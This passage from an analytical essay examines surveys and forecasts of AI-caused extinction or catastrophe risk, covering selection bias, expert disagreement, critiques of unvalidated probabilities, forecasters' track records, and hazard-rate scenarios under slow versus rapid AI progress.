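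Selection can also inflate estimates of the risk. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience an adapted version of the extinction question, and the average answer was 50.5 percent. AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by not mentioning risk in its invitations. In its 2023 survey, respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else.

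A median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of researchers in the 2024 survey said 1 percent or less and another quarter said 25 percent or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts of AI progress to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

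Some individuals' forecasts are far outside the range of these medians. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70 percent chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). That is an average hazard of 40 percent a year, about 600 times the LEAP experts' rate, although theirs is for a less extreme event and assumes nothing about regulation. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent but gave no date.

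Researchers express more concern when questions are less precise. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 percent found this very plausible and 33 percent somewhat plausible. "Plausible" has no agreed numerical meaning, so these answers can't be compared with a forecast of 0.3 percent by 2030.

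Good forecasters also disagree. In 2022, Samotsvety estimated a 25 percent chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, which implies an average hazard of about 0.37 percent a year. In the same year, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by the same date. Part of the gap comes from the different events, since an AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity, the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. But a twelvefold difference between two groups known for accuracy suggests that skill at forecasting other things doesn't settle this question.

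### Can anyone check these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Normal Tech, 2024, republished 2026) that none of these figures comes from a validated method. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: counting past events of the same kind, as insurers do with car accidents, calculating it from a reliable theory, or using personal judgment.

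They find the first two unavailable for extinction caused by AI. The choice of comparison group might change an estimate of accident risk by 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. But past extinctions and industrial revolutions provide no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Asteroid impacts are an exception among existential risks because researchers can calculate their probability from physics and past observations.

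The reference-class estimates in the previous section ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Samotsvety's pandemic forecast is better grounded. The group started from four pandemics in a century, then considered what might lower the figure (lessons from COVID-19, better treatments) or raise it (people's reluctance to accept restrictions again). Even that count required a choice, because deaths exceeded the threshold in 12 separate years, but those years belonged to only four pandemics. Someone forecasting AI catastrophe has to make the same kinds of adjustment without any past events to start from.

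Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these probabilities in policy, not to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the LEAP panel and thinks it extremely valuable. The two argue that a government that restricts the release of open AI models burdens particular people and owes them a better explanation than somebody's guess.

Forecasters have a partial answer. AI Impacts, writing about its own survey and not in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that every policy is a bet on the future, even if nobody states the odds. Where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of the decision-maker. The survey also disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. But AI Impacts agrees that its numbers aren't highly reliable, and would rather they led to serious study than to decisions based on the exact figures.

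This reply is a good argument against complacency, but it doesn't show that any estimated hazard rate is accurate. We can decide that a risk deserves attention with only a rough idea of its size, but we need far more precision to judge whether the hazard in 2060 will be half that of 2040. The critique therefore applies more strongly to the shape of the curve than to its general height.

Track records provide limited help in judging these forecasts. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved fairly soon, and nobody has tested them over periods as long as these. AIRO's models have caught up with superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, but superforecasters' own skill at forecasting AI catastrophes is unknown. For distant dates, the tournament scored forecasters on how well they predicted the others' answers, so its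 scoring can't detect an error that most participants share.

Harford suggests getting some evidence sooner from the smaller losses of life and money that AIRO also covers, since people can observe these but can't wait to see whether humanity dies out. LEAP's question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage also concerns an observable loss. The median expert gives a 25 percent chance that the event, if it happens, comes by 2031 and a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these by the 62 percent chance that it happens by 2050 gives about 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035.

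The forecasts imply a hazard of 3 percent a year until 2031, 5 percent a year from 2031 to 2035, and 4 percent a year from 2035 to 2050. One such question can't show much about the experts' accuracy, since the event would probably not have happened by 2035 even if they are right. Dozens of questions at different thresholds could show whether forecasters' estimates tend to be too high or too low, but not whether the same bias applies to events thousands of times larger.

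### If AI progresses faster than forecasters expect

Forecasters have a poor recent record on AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the hazard is constant, that implies about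 a 6 percent chance in the first year. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

One writer selected these forecasts and included his own, but the errors are in the same direction on several unrelated benchmarks. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A forecaster could therefore underestimate what AI can do and still accurately predict the harm it causes.

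If faster progress only brought the same dangers forward, the distant forecasts would hardly change. Suppose the AIRO hazard curve moves five years earlier, so that the more dangerous period starts now, and the hazard after 2100 stays at its late-century level. The risk by 2030 rises from 0.47 to 1.2 percent, but the risk by 2050 stays at 6 percent and the risk by 2100 stays at about 12 percent. The 2050 risk does not change because the dangerous years come sooner and calmer years take their place at the end of the period.

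LEAP's experts expect faster AI progress to change more than the timing of the risk. The institute asked them to consider a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. These are their median forecasts and the hazard rates those forecasts imply.

| AI progress by 2030 | Risk by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
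|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

With slow progress, the hazard peaks between 2031 and 2050. With rapid progress, it reaches a peak nearly five times as high before 2031 and stays there for two decades. A difference in timing alone can't explain this. If the most dangerous period under slow progress began today, the risk by 2030 would still be only 0.2 percent. The experts also put the risk by 2100 under slow progress at a fifth of the risk under rapid progress, though it should have caught up by then if slow progress only delayed the same dangers.

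Their written reasons support this reading. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises risk because governments and societies get less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If smaller disasters come early and governments act on them, fast progress could make the curve bend sooner without making the peak much higher.

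The effect of an error about progress also depends on how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. Giving rapid progress a one-quarter chance and slow progress three quarters produces risks of 0.31, 2 and 4 percent, close to the 0.3, 2 and 5 percent that LEAP's experts gave without any assumption about progress. If the chance of rapid progress were actually three quarters, the risks would be 0.77, 4 and 8 percent. This calculation ignores scenarios between rapid and slow progress and treats medians as averages, but it suggests that if the experts greatly underestimated the chance of rapid progress, the long-run risk would be roughly twice as high and the risk by 2030 more than twice as high.

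AIRO has a narrower version of the same test. In September, the models' median forecast for the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42, or from 0.47 to about 0.67 percent. The increase could mean that the danger comes earlier or that it is greater. Shifting the whole AIRO curve about nine months earlier would have the same effect on the risk by 2030 and leave the risk by 2050 at 6.1 percent. Multiplying the hazard by 1.42 throughout would raise the risk by 2050 to 8.4 percent. A forecast for 2050 under the same assumption would distinguish between these explanations.

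Forecasters may already have corrected some of their error. LEAP's experts answered in mid-2026, after much of the progress that had surprised them, and Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he fixed two mistakes at the end of 2025. But forecasts still seem somewhat cautious. The record score on the index reached 174 in November, four months before the date for which AIRO's models forecast 176. If the recent trend continues, the record will be close to 179 by that date.
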